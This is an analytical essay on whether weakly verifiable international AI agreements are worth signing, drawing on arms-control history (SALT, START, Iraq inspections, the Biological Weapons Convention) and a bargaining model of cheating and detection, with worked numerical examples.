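# Whether AI agreements with weak or no verification are worth having

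## What makes an agreement unverifiable, and the case for and against signing one

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, deploy or use. These agreements range from ratified treaties to joint statements by leaders, and rivals have sometimes held back from a weapon without any written agreement. In each case, every party gives up something in the expectation that the others will too, so each needs some way to know whether they have. A vial of anthrax or a computer program is much easier to hide from a competent spy than a battleship is.

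Governments and researchers have proposed limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, on its role in decisions to fire nuclear missiles, and on the size of training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Much of what these limits would cover is software, so outside observers would have little to inspect. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, point out that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one. States that want limits soon may have to choose between an agreement they can check only weakly and no agreement. People who have studied this choice disagree about which is better, and argue largely from the record of older weapons.

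### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party is complying. According to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, that judgment is made at the political level. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains why. Satellites, radars and inspectors gather data, and analysts sort it and reconcile conflicting data, but some uncertainty always remains, and the treaty's wording may not make clear whether a questionable activity is prohibited. Political leaders therefore have to decide whether a violation has occurred.

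A government that concludes another party has violated a treaty must then decide how to respond. It can raise the matter privately, take it to a commission set up by the treaty, build up its own forces, or withdraw. The Congressional Research Service calls this step resolution, though the more common word is enforcement. Enforcement can fail even when verification succeeds. Many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s believed that the United States would not respond even to Soviet violations it had detected, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. Some concluded that the treaties were a bad bargain no matter how closely compliance was monitored.

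No treaty is "100% verifiable", as the Congressional Research Service puts it, so governments have had to define how much verification is enough. In the 1970s the United States required "adequate" verification, which meant high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. Officials under President Reagan thought this too lax, because the Soviet Union might also break provisions of no military importance and make the United States look weak. They asked for "effective" verification, which would catch those breaches as well. As described in Senate testimony, the two standards were much alike. Krass, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 1985, concluded that only the "adequate" standard could sustain a workable system. He also warned that arguments about verification very often stand in for deeper disagreements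 about military doctrine and about whether arms control is a good idea.

Under the older test, an agreement is unverifiable if the other parties would probably not detect a breach in time to respond. It is partly verifiable if they can check some obligations or sites but not others. Timing matters as much as detection, since the same satellites may be good enough when cheating takes five years to produce an advantage and useless when it takes a month. The size of the advantage matters too. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives the example of a state skilled in nuclear technology. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less close monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance much more when the other side expects none.

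### Four points on a scale

The weakest kind of agreement is a leaders' statement of intent. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an adversary could probably not observe a breach of any limit on AI in nuclear command. A ratified treaty can be almost as weak. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on 31 December 2012. The limit did not apply before that date, so neither country could violate it earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service, they did not agree on which warheads counted, each side declared its own number, and neither could confirm the other's. Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, told senators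 that detailed checks were unnecessary because the treaty "simply codifies unilateral announced intentions and reductions".

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 clearly bans germ weapons and lets states take complaints to the UN Security Council. But it has no inspectorate to establish the facts, so a state that suspects another must rely on its own evidence. Violations are hard to prove because the agents are microscopic and many have peaceful uses.

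Limits are easier to verify when satellites can observe what is restricted. The SALT I agreement of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year held each to two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors per site. Each side checked the other with its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known as national technical means, and both promised not to obstruct them. The choice of what to limit also helped. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the superpowers' treaties mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly, through counting rules.

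Limits with on-site inspection are the most verifiable. The START treaty of 1991 required each side to give the other a declaration of its forces and their locations, then let the other side's inspectors arrive at short notice to count the warheads on a missile. Its successor, New START, produced 16 American inspections in Russia, 17 Russian inspections in the United States and more than 1,700 exchanges of notifications in its first eleven months. Even this much checking gave confidence but not certainty. Mayhew and colleagues report that New START had expired by April 2026 with nothing to replace it.

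### Closed and open deals

Coe and Vaynman divide this scale into closed and open deals. In a closed deal, such as SALT I, each side checks compliance only by what it can observe without the other's help. In an open deal, such as START, the monitored side cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors. Using a formal model, they conclude that a closed deal can hold if unaided observation is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat. Such a deal suits warships, which are large and look different from merchant vessels, but not cyber weapons of similar military effect.

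Two sides cannot always open up enough to satisfy each other, because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets that help an adversary. This is the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may leave knowing how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use the access to overthrow it. Iraq kept resisting inspections after it had suspended its weapons programmes.

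In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply this reasoning to 24 military technologies. They assess how easily an observer can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. When the two versions look alike and the technology is deeply integrated, detecting a violation requires inspection so close that it reveals too much else. They call this the "dead zone", and find that states failed to agree limits on almost every technology in it. They expect military AI to fall in this zone, and suggest limiting what states visibly do with AI rather than what they possess, though other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

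### The case for agreements with weak checks

In a survey written at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth offer the fullest historical argument that such agreements can be worth having. Their cases range from ancient Hindu prohibitions on poisoned arrows to modern bans on land mines. They count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use. This is a demanding standard, and a declaration that changed only the tone of diplomacy would not meet it.

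Success depends, they argue, on desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, a term that covers needless suffering, indiscriminate harm and the power to upset a military or social order. The medieval popes' ban on the crossbow failed because the crossbow worked too well. Feasibility has four parts:

- whether the states agree clearly on what is forbidden;
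- whether they are able to comply;
- whether they can verify that others comply;
- how many states have to join for the limit to mean anything.

Whether an agreement holds depends largely on how clear its rules are. Soldiers on both sides can understand "no gas", whereas rules that allowed bombers or submarines to attack some targets but not others broke down in wartime.

Lamberth and Scharre find that an arms control agreement doesn't need formal verification, but that states must be able to observe compliance somehow, whether through inspectors, satellites or spies. None of the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas had a formal verification regime. An agreement's legal status seems to have had little bearing on whether states obeyed it. When they did, it was mostly because they feared an opponent would retaliate in kind,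 and that fear works only if the opponent can detect a violation. In their shorter 2023 version, Lamberth and Scharre call the ability to verify essential to long-term success, and neither version supports an agreement that nobody could ever check.

They reject a ban on all military AI as about as practical as a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization" would have been. They find limits on particular uses more promising, along with confidence-building measures, such as data exchanges or hotlines, that reduce suspicion without proving compliance. They argue that part of an agreement's value is that later ones tend to build on it, as the ban on cluster munitions built on the ban on land mines, and that partial success can still reduce harm.

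Both claims can be tested against history. If restraint depends on whether states can see a breach, it should last where they can and decay where they cannot. A long-lived ban on something invisible would count against the first claim, as would repeated open violations by states that knew they were being watched. If small agreements lead to larger ones, weak agreements should fairly often acquire better checks or stricter limits. Agreements that stay weak for decades are evidence against the second claim.

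### The case against, and the demand for verification first

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that signing an agreement would leave the United States worse off. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They mainly argue that compliance would be uneven, because the United States and its allies have courts and agencies that enforce treaties at home and so would more or less obey a limit on AI, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The German case is at least as much about enforcement as about detection, since by their own account the other parties knew of the violations and did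 nothing effective. They add that the honest side stops learning about a weapon it has given up while the cheating side carries on. This is close to what critics call lulling, in which an agreement allegedly makes a party neglect its defences or become less watchful.

This claim can be checked against how governments have behaved. If it is right, authoritarian governments will break inconvenient limits when they can, democracies will keep them, and this will put the democracies at a disadvantage. Lamberth and Scharre partly agree. They report that domestic institutions can make democracies somewhat slower to abandon a treaty that an opponent has broken, though unilateral restraint is rare.

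Dodge and Hochberg also say China wants AI arms control because it is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain from slowing the leader. If so, China's interest should fade as the gap closes. Vaynman and Volpe describe roughly the opposite with nuclear weapons, where China has seemed unwilling to consider limits until it catches up.

Their other main argument is that AI gives inspectors nothing to count. Arms control caps inventories, but the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over processor time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg argue that none of these can be inspected or capped. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, with their editing. The argument would fail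 if inspectors could count even one essential input.

Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and to press its allies to do the same. They cite estimates that the West will control these chokepoints for five to ten years, and say good policy could make it ten. They concede that current controls leak, citing a Singapore fraud case over servers containing restricted chips and attempts by Chinese entities to use the same chips through cloud services. Evidence on smuggling therefore matters for their proposal as well as for any treaty that limits chips. Evidence on whether export controls push China to build its own chip industry faster, a risk Scharre and Lamberth raise, also matters.

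Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, share the distrust but conclude that agreements "must be backed by verification mechanisms". They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and they think those risks, including human extinction, may require international agreements. But the same stakes would tempt states to cheat and to spend billions of dollars hiding it. They therefore want verification to make violations far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long, though they allow that weaker measures could be useful in combination.

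Scher and Thiergart reject Dodge and Hochberg's view that there is nothing to count. They write that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, and that inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres now if governments let them in. Most of the more technical methods need years of research first. They doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably find secret data centres on their own, so a limit on compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, would have to be what Coe and Vaynman call an open deal. Scharre and Lamberth are less strict and would accept national intelligence wherever it provides enough information. Scher and Thiergart also grant that strong export controls and very secure model weights might make cooperation unnecessary, at least in the short term. Their own approach assumes that the major powers want an agreement enough to admit one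 another's inspectors. Past negotiations over inspection are the closest evidence of how often rivals have wanted one that much.

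## When a promise holds without inspectors: temptation, detection and secrecy

Two governments can both prefer an agreement to an arms race and still fail to keep one, because each may do better by cheating while the other complies. Coe and Vaynman built a bargaining model to find out when a state will cheat. In the model, a workable agreement needs enough detection to deter cheating, but not so much inspection that the inspected state is no longer safe.

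### How the model works

State A watches state B, which might arm. In each round, the two divide something they both want, such as disputed territory. A first either makes an offer or takes costly action against B. Costly action covers invasion, air strikes, sanctions and a build-up of A's own forces, since all of these are expensive and preserve A's power relative to B's. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to allow monitoring and then accepts or refuses the offer, and refusal leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms, which may or may not produce a weapon that round. A then receives a signal that may or may not reveal the investment, and the next round begins.

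Without a deal, B arms, because a new weapon would improve its prospects in a conflict and A would have to offer more to keep the peace. Whether A tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race, the two sides waste resources. B also keeps monitors out because they would learn things that help A in a fight. It isn't trying to conceal the arming, which A takes for granted.

A deal saves these costs. B promises not to arm, and in return A offers B a better settlement. If A detects cheating, both sides go back to what they would have done without a deal. In a closed deal, A relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted communications. Such a deal can hold if

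δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where:

- δ is the weight B puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1;
- λ is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds in producing the weapon;
- τ is the chance that A detects a round of cheating that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the joint gain from the deal, meaning what the two sides together save by avoiding arming or conflict;
- k is what a round of cheating costs B;
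- G is how much better off B is with the weapon than it would be after A had caught and punished it. Coe and Vaynman write this as the difference between two values, W and V.

The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. B gives up k now and has a chance λ of gaining G in the next round. The left side is what B expects to lose, which Coe and Vaynman derive in their online appendix. A can offer at most all of S for compliance, because if it gave away more it would be better off without the deal. If B cheats, it keeps that reward only when the attempt fails and goes undetected, which has probability (1 − λ)(1 − τ). The term in square brackets is one minus that probability, which is the chance that B loses the reward.

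### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and describe no real weapon. Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 1.

Suppose first that G = 1. The right side is −0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2 × 1), or 0.08. If A has no chance of detecting anything, the left side is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.18, so B complies. Even successful cheating would forfeit the deal, so B would give up a reward worth 1 for a weapon worth 1 and lose 0.1 by making the attempt.

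If G = 4, the right side rises to 0.62. The left side is 0.18 + 0.72τ, so τ must be at least 0.44 ÷ 0.72, or about 61%. Raising S to 1.5 lowers the requirement to about 32%, because B has more to lose. States that would save a great deal by avoiding an arms race can therefore accept weaker monitoring than states that would save little.

The speed of cheating matters even more, as the last two rows of the table show.

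| Case | G | S | λ | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small temptation | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | None |
| Large temptation | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | About 61% |
| Large temptation, more valuable deal | 4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | About 32% |
| Large temptation, slower cheating | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | About 21% |
| Large temptation, faster cheating | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | No level is enough |

With λ = 0.3, even certain detection fails, because B is too likely to have the weapon before A can react. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that rounds are short, so that B makes little progress before A can respond. That assumption is safe for a battleship, which takes years to build, but much less safe for AI.

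The example also departs from the full model, in which S and G both follow from what the two states would do without a deal and so tend to move together. The table varies them separately only to show how each affects the inequality.

### The ceiling that secrecy sets

When A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can admit inspectors to provide the missing information. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation. Suppose B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, A would know at once that B was arming, so its response would be no slower than without a deal. Signing would leave A no worse off militarily, and both sides would save money for as long as the deal lasted. This partly answers the argument that an agreement with a faster rival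 is always a trap, but it applies only to agreements with very good monitoring.

In practice inspectors learn more than whether B is complying, which is why the transparency–security trade-off exists. An open deal therefore also requires that each side prefer the deal to walking out. A could walk out and use what the inspectors had learned to attack B or to outbuild it. B could expel the inspectors and then arm. If these two exits are together worth more than the deal, no division of the deal's value will keep both sides in. A's exit is worth more when inspectors reveal more, so there is a limit to how much openness B can safely allow.

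Suppose in the example that B cannot safely allow monitoring that would catch more than 50% of cheating. The deal with G = 4 and S = 1 needs 61%, so it is impossible, even though both states would be better off with it. The deal with S = 1.5 needs only 32% and survives. (The 50% is another illustrative number, and for simplicity the example ignores the fact that A can punish B more harshly while B is open.)

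How much inspection a state will accept depends mostly on what other secrets lie near the thing to be inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Weaponisation is quick, could happen at many military bases, and looks like ordinary explosives testing. A production ban therefore needs much less intrusive inspection. A state with a free press and privately owned facilities also has less left to hide than one whose government runs the factories and controls the news.

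States may want to hide weakness as much as strength. In the early 1930s, British officials opposed inspections of land and air forces because these would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If that had happened, France might have stopped believing in Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

Negotiators can sometimes make inspections acceptable by designing them to reveal fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union verify limits on medium-range missiles by inspecting each other's sites "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the next round of talks they asked for access to one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without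 revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both governments came to think this posed only a mild risk to their secrets, and they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The American negotiators understood that the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations, but accepting less verification made the agreement possible.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up an inspection commission, UNSCOM, to make sure that Iraq gave up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. In 2003 the United States invaded, mistakenly believing that Iraq still had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman use the case to show what happens when the minimum is high and the ceiling is low.

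The United States could not have relied on a closed deal with Iraq. A deal would have spared both countries enormous costs, so S was large, which on its own would lower the detection needed. But Iraq was also very tempted to cheat. Both Saddam Hussein and the United States expected these weapons, above all nuclear ones, to shift the balance of power sharply, so G was large. Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon before the war and kept its scientists afterwards, so λ was large too. American intelligence was poor at detecting this work. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme before 1991. It hid most of its biological programme for years after that, and the programme came to light only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

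Coe and Vaynman argue that sufficiently thorough inspections were feasible. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, established the facts at modest cost in the middle of an insurgency. Saddam found such inspections unacceptable because the United States was also trying to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security in this way. On tapes that American forces later captured, senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

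Coe and Vaynman note that an impartial monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. That works only if neither side can use the monitor to spy on the other, and the United States apparently used UNSCOM, an international body, to spy on Iraq.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), inspections had largely disarmed Iraq, but nobody outside the country believed it. American analysts, the journal adds, came to assume that the regime was deceptive because it had weapons to hide. They had some reason for suspicion. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

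Braut-Hegghammer (2020) offers a rival explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma*, arguing that Iraq's leaders had no good option. Revealing more about past weapons made it less likely that the sanctions would end, but continued denial also kept them in place. If so, Iraq expected little reward for complying and might not have cooperated even if inspections had been harmless. In the model, A can always offer a large enough reward and B believes A will deliver it, whereas Iraq apparently did not believe that it would be rewarded.

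Braut-Hegghammer also finds that the leadership had trouble getting subordinates to do what it wanted. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a seminar with the same scholar, Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991. Yet its officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Their behavior is hard to explain with a model that treats each state as a single calculating actor.

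Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that, without the trade-off, the United States would have satisfied itself that Iraq was complying and the war would not have happened. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, reviews twenty years of scholarship and finds it divided. One school holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists. The other holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case a clean inspection report might have changed little. The claim about the war depends on the first school being right. Whichever school is right, the tapes fairly directly support the narrower claim that Saddam obstructed inspectors because they threatened the regime.

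### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies by distinguishability and integration, which correspond to the minimum and the ceiling. The minimum rises when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and the ceiling falls when the armed forces and the economy use a technology widely. Distinguishability depends on a technology's physical properties, whether its military and civilian versions develop along the same path, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other.

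A technology that is difficult on only one dimension can still be manageable. A uranium enrichment plant looks much the same whether it supplies power stations or bombs, but nuclear facilities are separate from most of a country's military and industry, so many states have accepted close inspection of them. Warships are the opposite case. They have many uses but are easy to recognize, so intelligence services can watch them without going aboard.

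Anti-satellite weapons were hard to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft, and inspecting them could reveal military secrets. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to disable it. Soviet negotiators in the late 1970s wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check. By the 1980s, the Americans also thought that letting inspectors see their space systems would reveal too much about the rest of their forces. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

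Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be at least as difficult, but they are extrapolating from other technologies. Their 24 cases are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only improve the performance of other weapons, which is largely what AI does. They also consider only the effect of the technology with everything else equal, so a strong enough fear of AI could outweigh the obstacles they describe.

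*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts their reasoning for AI in general but reaches a different conclusion about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage. A project to build it would need both identifiable AI chips and the very largest data centres, a combination that would distinguish it from most civilian AI. Nobody has built it yet, so neither the economy nor the armed forces depend on it. A government could limit what inspectors might learn by keeping the chips that train such a system separate from those that run military AI.

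This argument is stronger on integration than on distinguishability. The case for distinguishability rests on the combination of data centre size and chip type, but a company training a large commercial model may need the same chips at the same scale. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that checking would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

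### How well the assumptions fit AI

Coe and Vaynman make three assumptions that are reasonable for many older weapons and doubtful for AI.

The worked example assumes no false alarms, so A may miss cheating but never accuses a state that has complied. Coe and Vaynman write that a modest rate of false alarms would not change the nature of their results, though a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain. But even a low rate can matter. Suppose A wrongly accuses a compliant B in one round out of twenty, and every accusation permanently ends the deal. Honesty then protects B less, and the deal is worth less to both sides because a mistake will probably end it eventually. With G = 4 and S = 1.5, the required chance of detection rises from about 32% to about 64%, above the 50% ceiling. States can limit the damage by investigating an alarm before they punish anyone. But an investigation can feed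 suspicion, as it did in Iraq. AI use may also be hard to investigate, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that successful cheating becomes public at once, because B would show off its new weapon to win concessions. That is plausible for a nuclear bomb, but in a footnote they cite research showing that a state may hide its strength when revealing it would let an opponent take effective countermeasures. A government that had secretly trained a more capable AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for instance to speed up research or break into a rival's networks. If B could keep both its new advantage and the reward for apparent compliance, the first λ in the inequality would drop out. The easy deal, with G = 1, would then need about an 11% chance of detection instead of none, and the deal with G = 4 and S =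 1.5 would need about 57%.

The most important assumption is that A can still act after B succeeds. In the model, a newly armed B gets a better settlement, but A can still bargain or fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a game to model a case in which this may no longer be true. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, and its rival, which fears for its sovereignty afterwards, can attack only beforehand. The leading state therefore looks for ways to show that it would not abuse its power, such as limiting its own options or making sacrifices that a more aggressive government would refuse to make. An agreement that reveals cheating only after the cheating has succeeded is useless to that rival. In the worked example with S = 1, even certain detection fails once G exceeds about 5.6.

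*The Manhattan Trap* disputes that G is large. A race to superintelligence could provoke a war, end in loss of control over the system, or give a few people the power to overthrow their own government. The paper argues that leaders who understood this would not want to build superintelligence so long as they thought others were holding back, and that verification could be "far from perfect". In the model, this puts superintelligence in the first row of the table, where a deal needs no detection. The argument is sound if leaders see superintelligence this way, but the paper also describes a government that is 90% confident of controlling its own system, sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one, and therefore races. A government could plausibly be that confident in its own engineers, so it would be unwise to rely on fear alone.

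*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country has to respond if another secretly breaks an AI agreement. In the model, two countries agree to pause the development of more capable AI when one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the pause. But both countries keep acquiring chips, so a follower that cheats later can move faster. After 12 months of compliance it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.74, although neither country's AI has improved during the pause.

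Detection need not be very likely to deter cheating under these conditions. In Gan's example, compliance is worth 2.5 to the follower, a successful breakout 3.2, and a breakout that the leader catches in time 1.0. A 32% chance of timely detection therefore makes cheating no better than complying. (This figure matches one in the worked example only by coincidence.) At that level, however, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that cares about whether cheating would succeed, as well as whether it is deterred, would want a much higher chance of detection.

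As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring has to detect cheating faster, which costs more. In Gan's main case, after 18.9 months the cost exceeds what the two countries gain from cooperating. If the leader takes two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. At the original cost, the agreement is also ruled out if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact time limits mean little. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it depends only on a fixed gap in capability and a growing stock of chips.

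A threat to restart also has to be believable. Gan replaces the assumed risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than join the race, even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause, and a little over four months later, monitoring the agreement takes too many resources. Gan assumes that findings are truthful and counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If the inspectors also learned military secrets, as Saddam feared they would, the period in which an agreement could hold would be even shorter.

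## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspectors for more than fifty years. For roughly the first seventeen of those years, the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three main sponsors, secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Supporters and critics of AI agreements both cite the treaty, but they tend to focus on different parts of its record.

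### What the treaty bans, and why nobody checks

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines, justifies both the kind and the amount. Because the ban depends on purpose and lists no organisms, it covers ones that nobody had made in 1972. But the same flask of anthrax can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, so an inspector would have to work out what its owner meant to do with it. The treaty also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread such agents. It doesn't mention using them, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited that, though members confirmed in 1996 that use would break this treaty too.

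Britain proposed the ban. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft would have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the Americans and Soviets dropped both when they settled the wording. The Soviet Union had at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. In 1971 it agreed to one, but only without verification, and Britain and the United States accepted that condition to get its signature.

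American officials gave way easily because they thought little was at stake. President Nixon had announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, so signing the convention required it to give up almost nothing more. Officials had concluded that germ weapons lacked military usefulness. Lewis (2026) explains in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that such weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, and may well infect the attacker. Nixon also had a nuclear arsenal, and told an aide, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." In private he called the convention a "jackass treaty".

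In Coe and Vaynman's model, there is little temptation to cheat on a deal like this, so it can hold even if cheating can't be detected. The weak point in Nixon's reasoning was that it relied on an American estimate of what germ weapons were worth, when the deal depended on what Soviet generals and scientists thought they were worth.

### What a member can do about a suspected breach

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for a meeting of all the members. Cuba did this in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had released a crop-eating insect over the island the previous year. Both sides presented evidence, but the meeting had no investigators of its own to send. Nine of the governments that then gave written opinions found that the evidence did not support Cuba's claim, while China and Vietnam called the evidence inconclusive.

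The other route is a complaint to the UN Security Council, which can open an investigation that the convention's members must cooperate with. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the investigation. Russia has made the only formal complaint so far. In 2022 it alleged that the United States was running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, a widely debunked claim, and only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Britain and the United States never used this procedure against the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed any inquiry into itself.

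### The Soviet programme after 1972

Soviet work on germ weapons began in 1928. Leitenberg reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Until then, Soviet and American weapons scientists had produced more dangerous strains by selecting mutants. The expanded programme used genetic engineering for the same purposes, which included making germs resistant to antibiotics and changing their surfaces to defeat vaccines and delay diagnosis.

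Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade interviewing former Soviet scientists and others. Their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the programme's workforce at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. These sites belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and to Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation.

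At least seven or eight plants stood ready to start production if a major war seemed likely, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. This would have made any inspection harder, because much of the threat lay in spare capacity rather than stored bombs. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The stockpiles still held older strains that had not been genetically engineered. The delivery systems were sprayers and bomblets carried by aircraft, which could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Leitenberg infers that the targets were Europe and China.

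Western governments were slow to learn about the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax killed between 65 and 100 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin did not concede until 1992 that a military facility had caused the outbreak. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of the 2012 history, quotes the book's judgment that American intelligence on the subject was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s. The decisive evidence came in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a large Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme.

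The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after being caught. Britain and the United States protested jointly in March 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen further occasions, up to July 1991, on which President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher or their senior officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Other internal documents, published in translation by the National Security Archive (2010), show that Soviet leaders debated the cover-up after the defection and decided to continue it.

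Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the officers who ran it in their posts. That September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to its military biological sites, but Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that three Ministry of Defence laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and in 2021 the US State Department assessed that Russia still had an offensive programme. American and European governments also had no right under the treaty to inspect the civilian sites run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, but they paid to convert them, which gave their staff enough access to confirm that the work there had become legitimate.

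### Whether the treaty made things worse

Dodge and Hochberg mainly argue that authoritarian governments will cheat on arms control while democracies comply, and no case fits that argument better than the Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention's failure to stop the Soviet programme doesn't mean it caused the programme. The Soviet Union had been making germ weapons for more than forty years when it signed, and had already decided to expand the programme.

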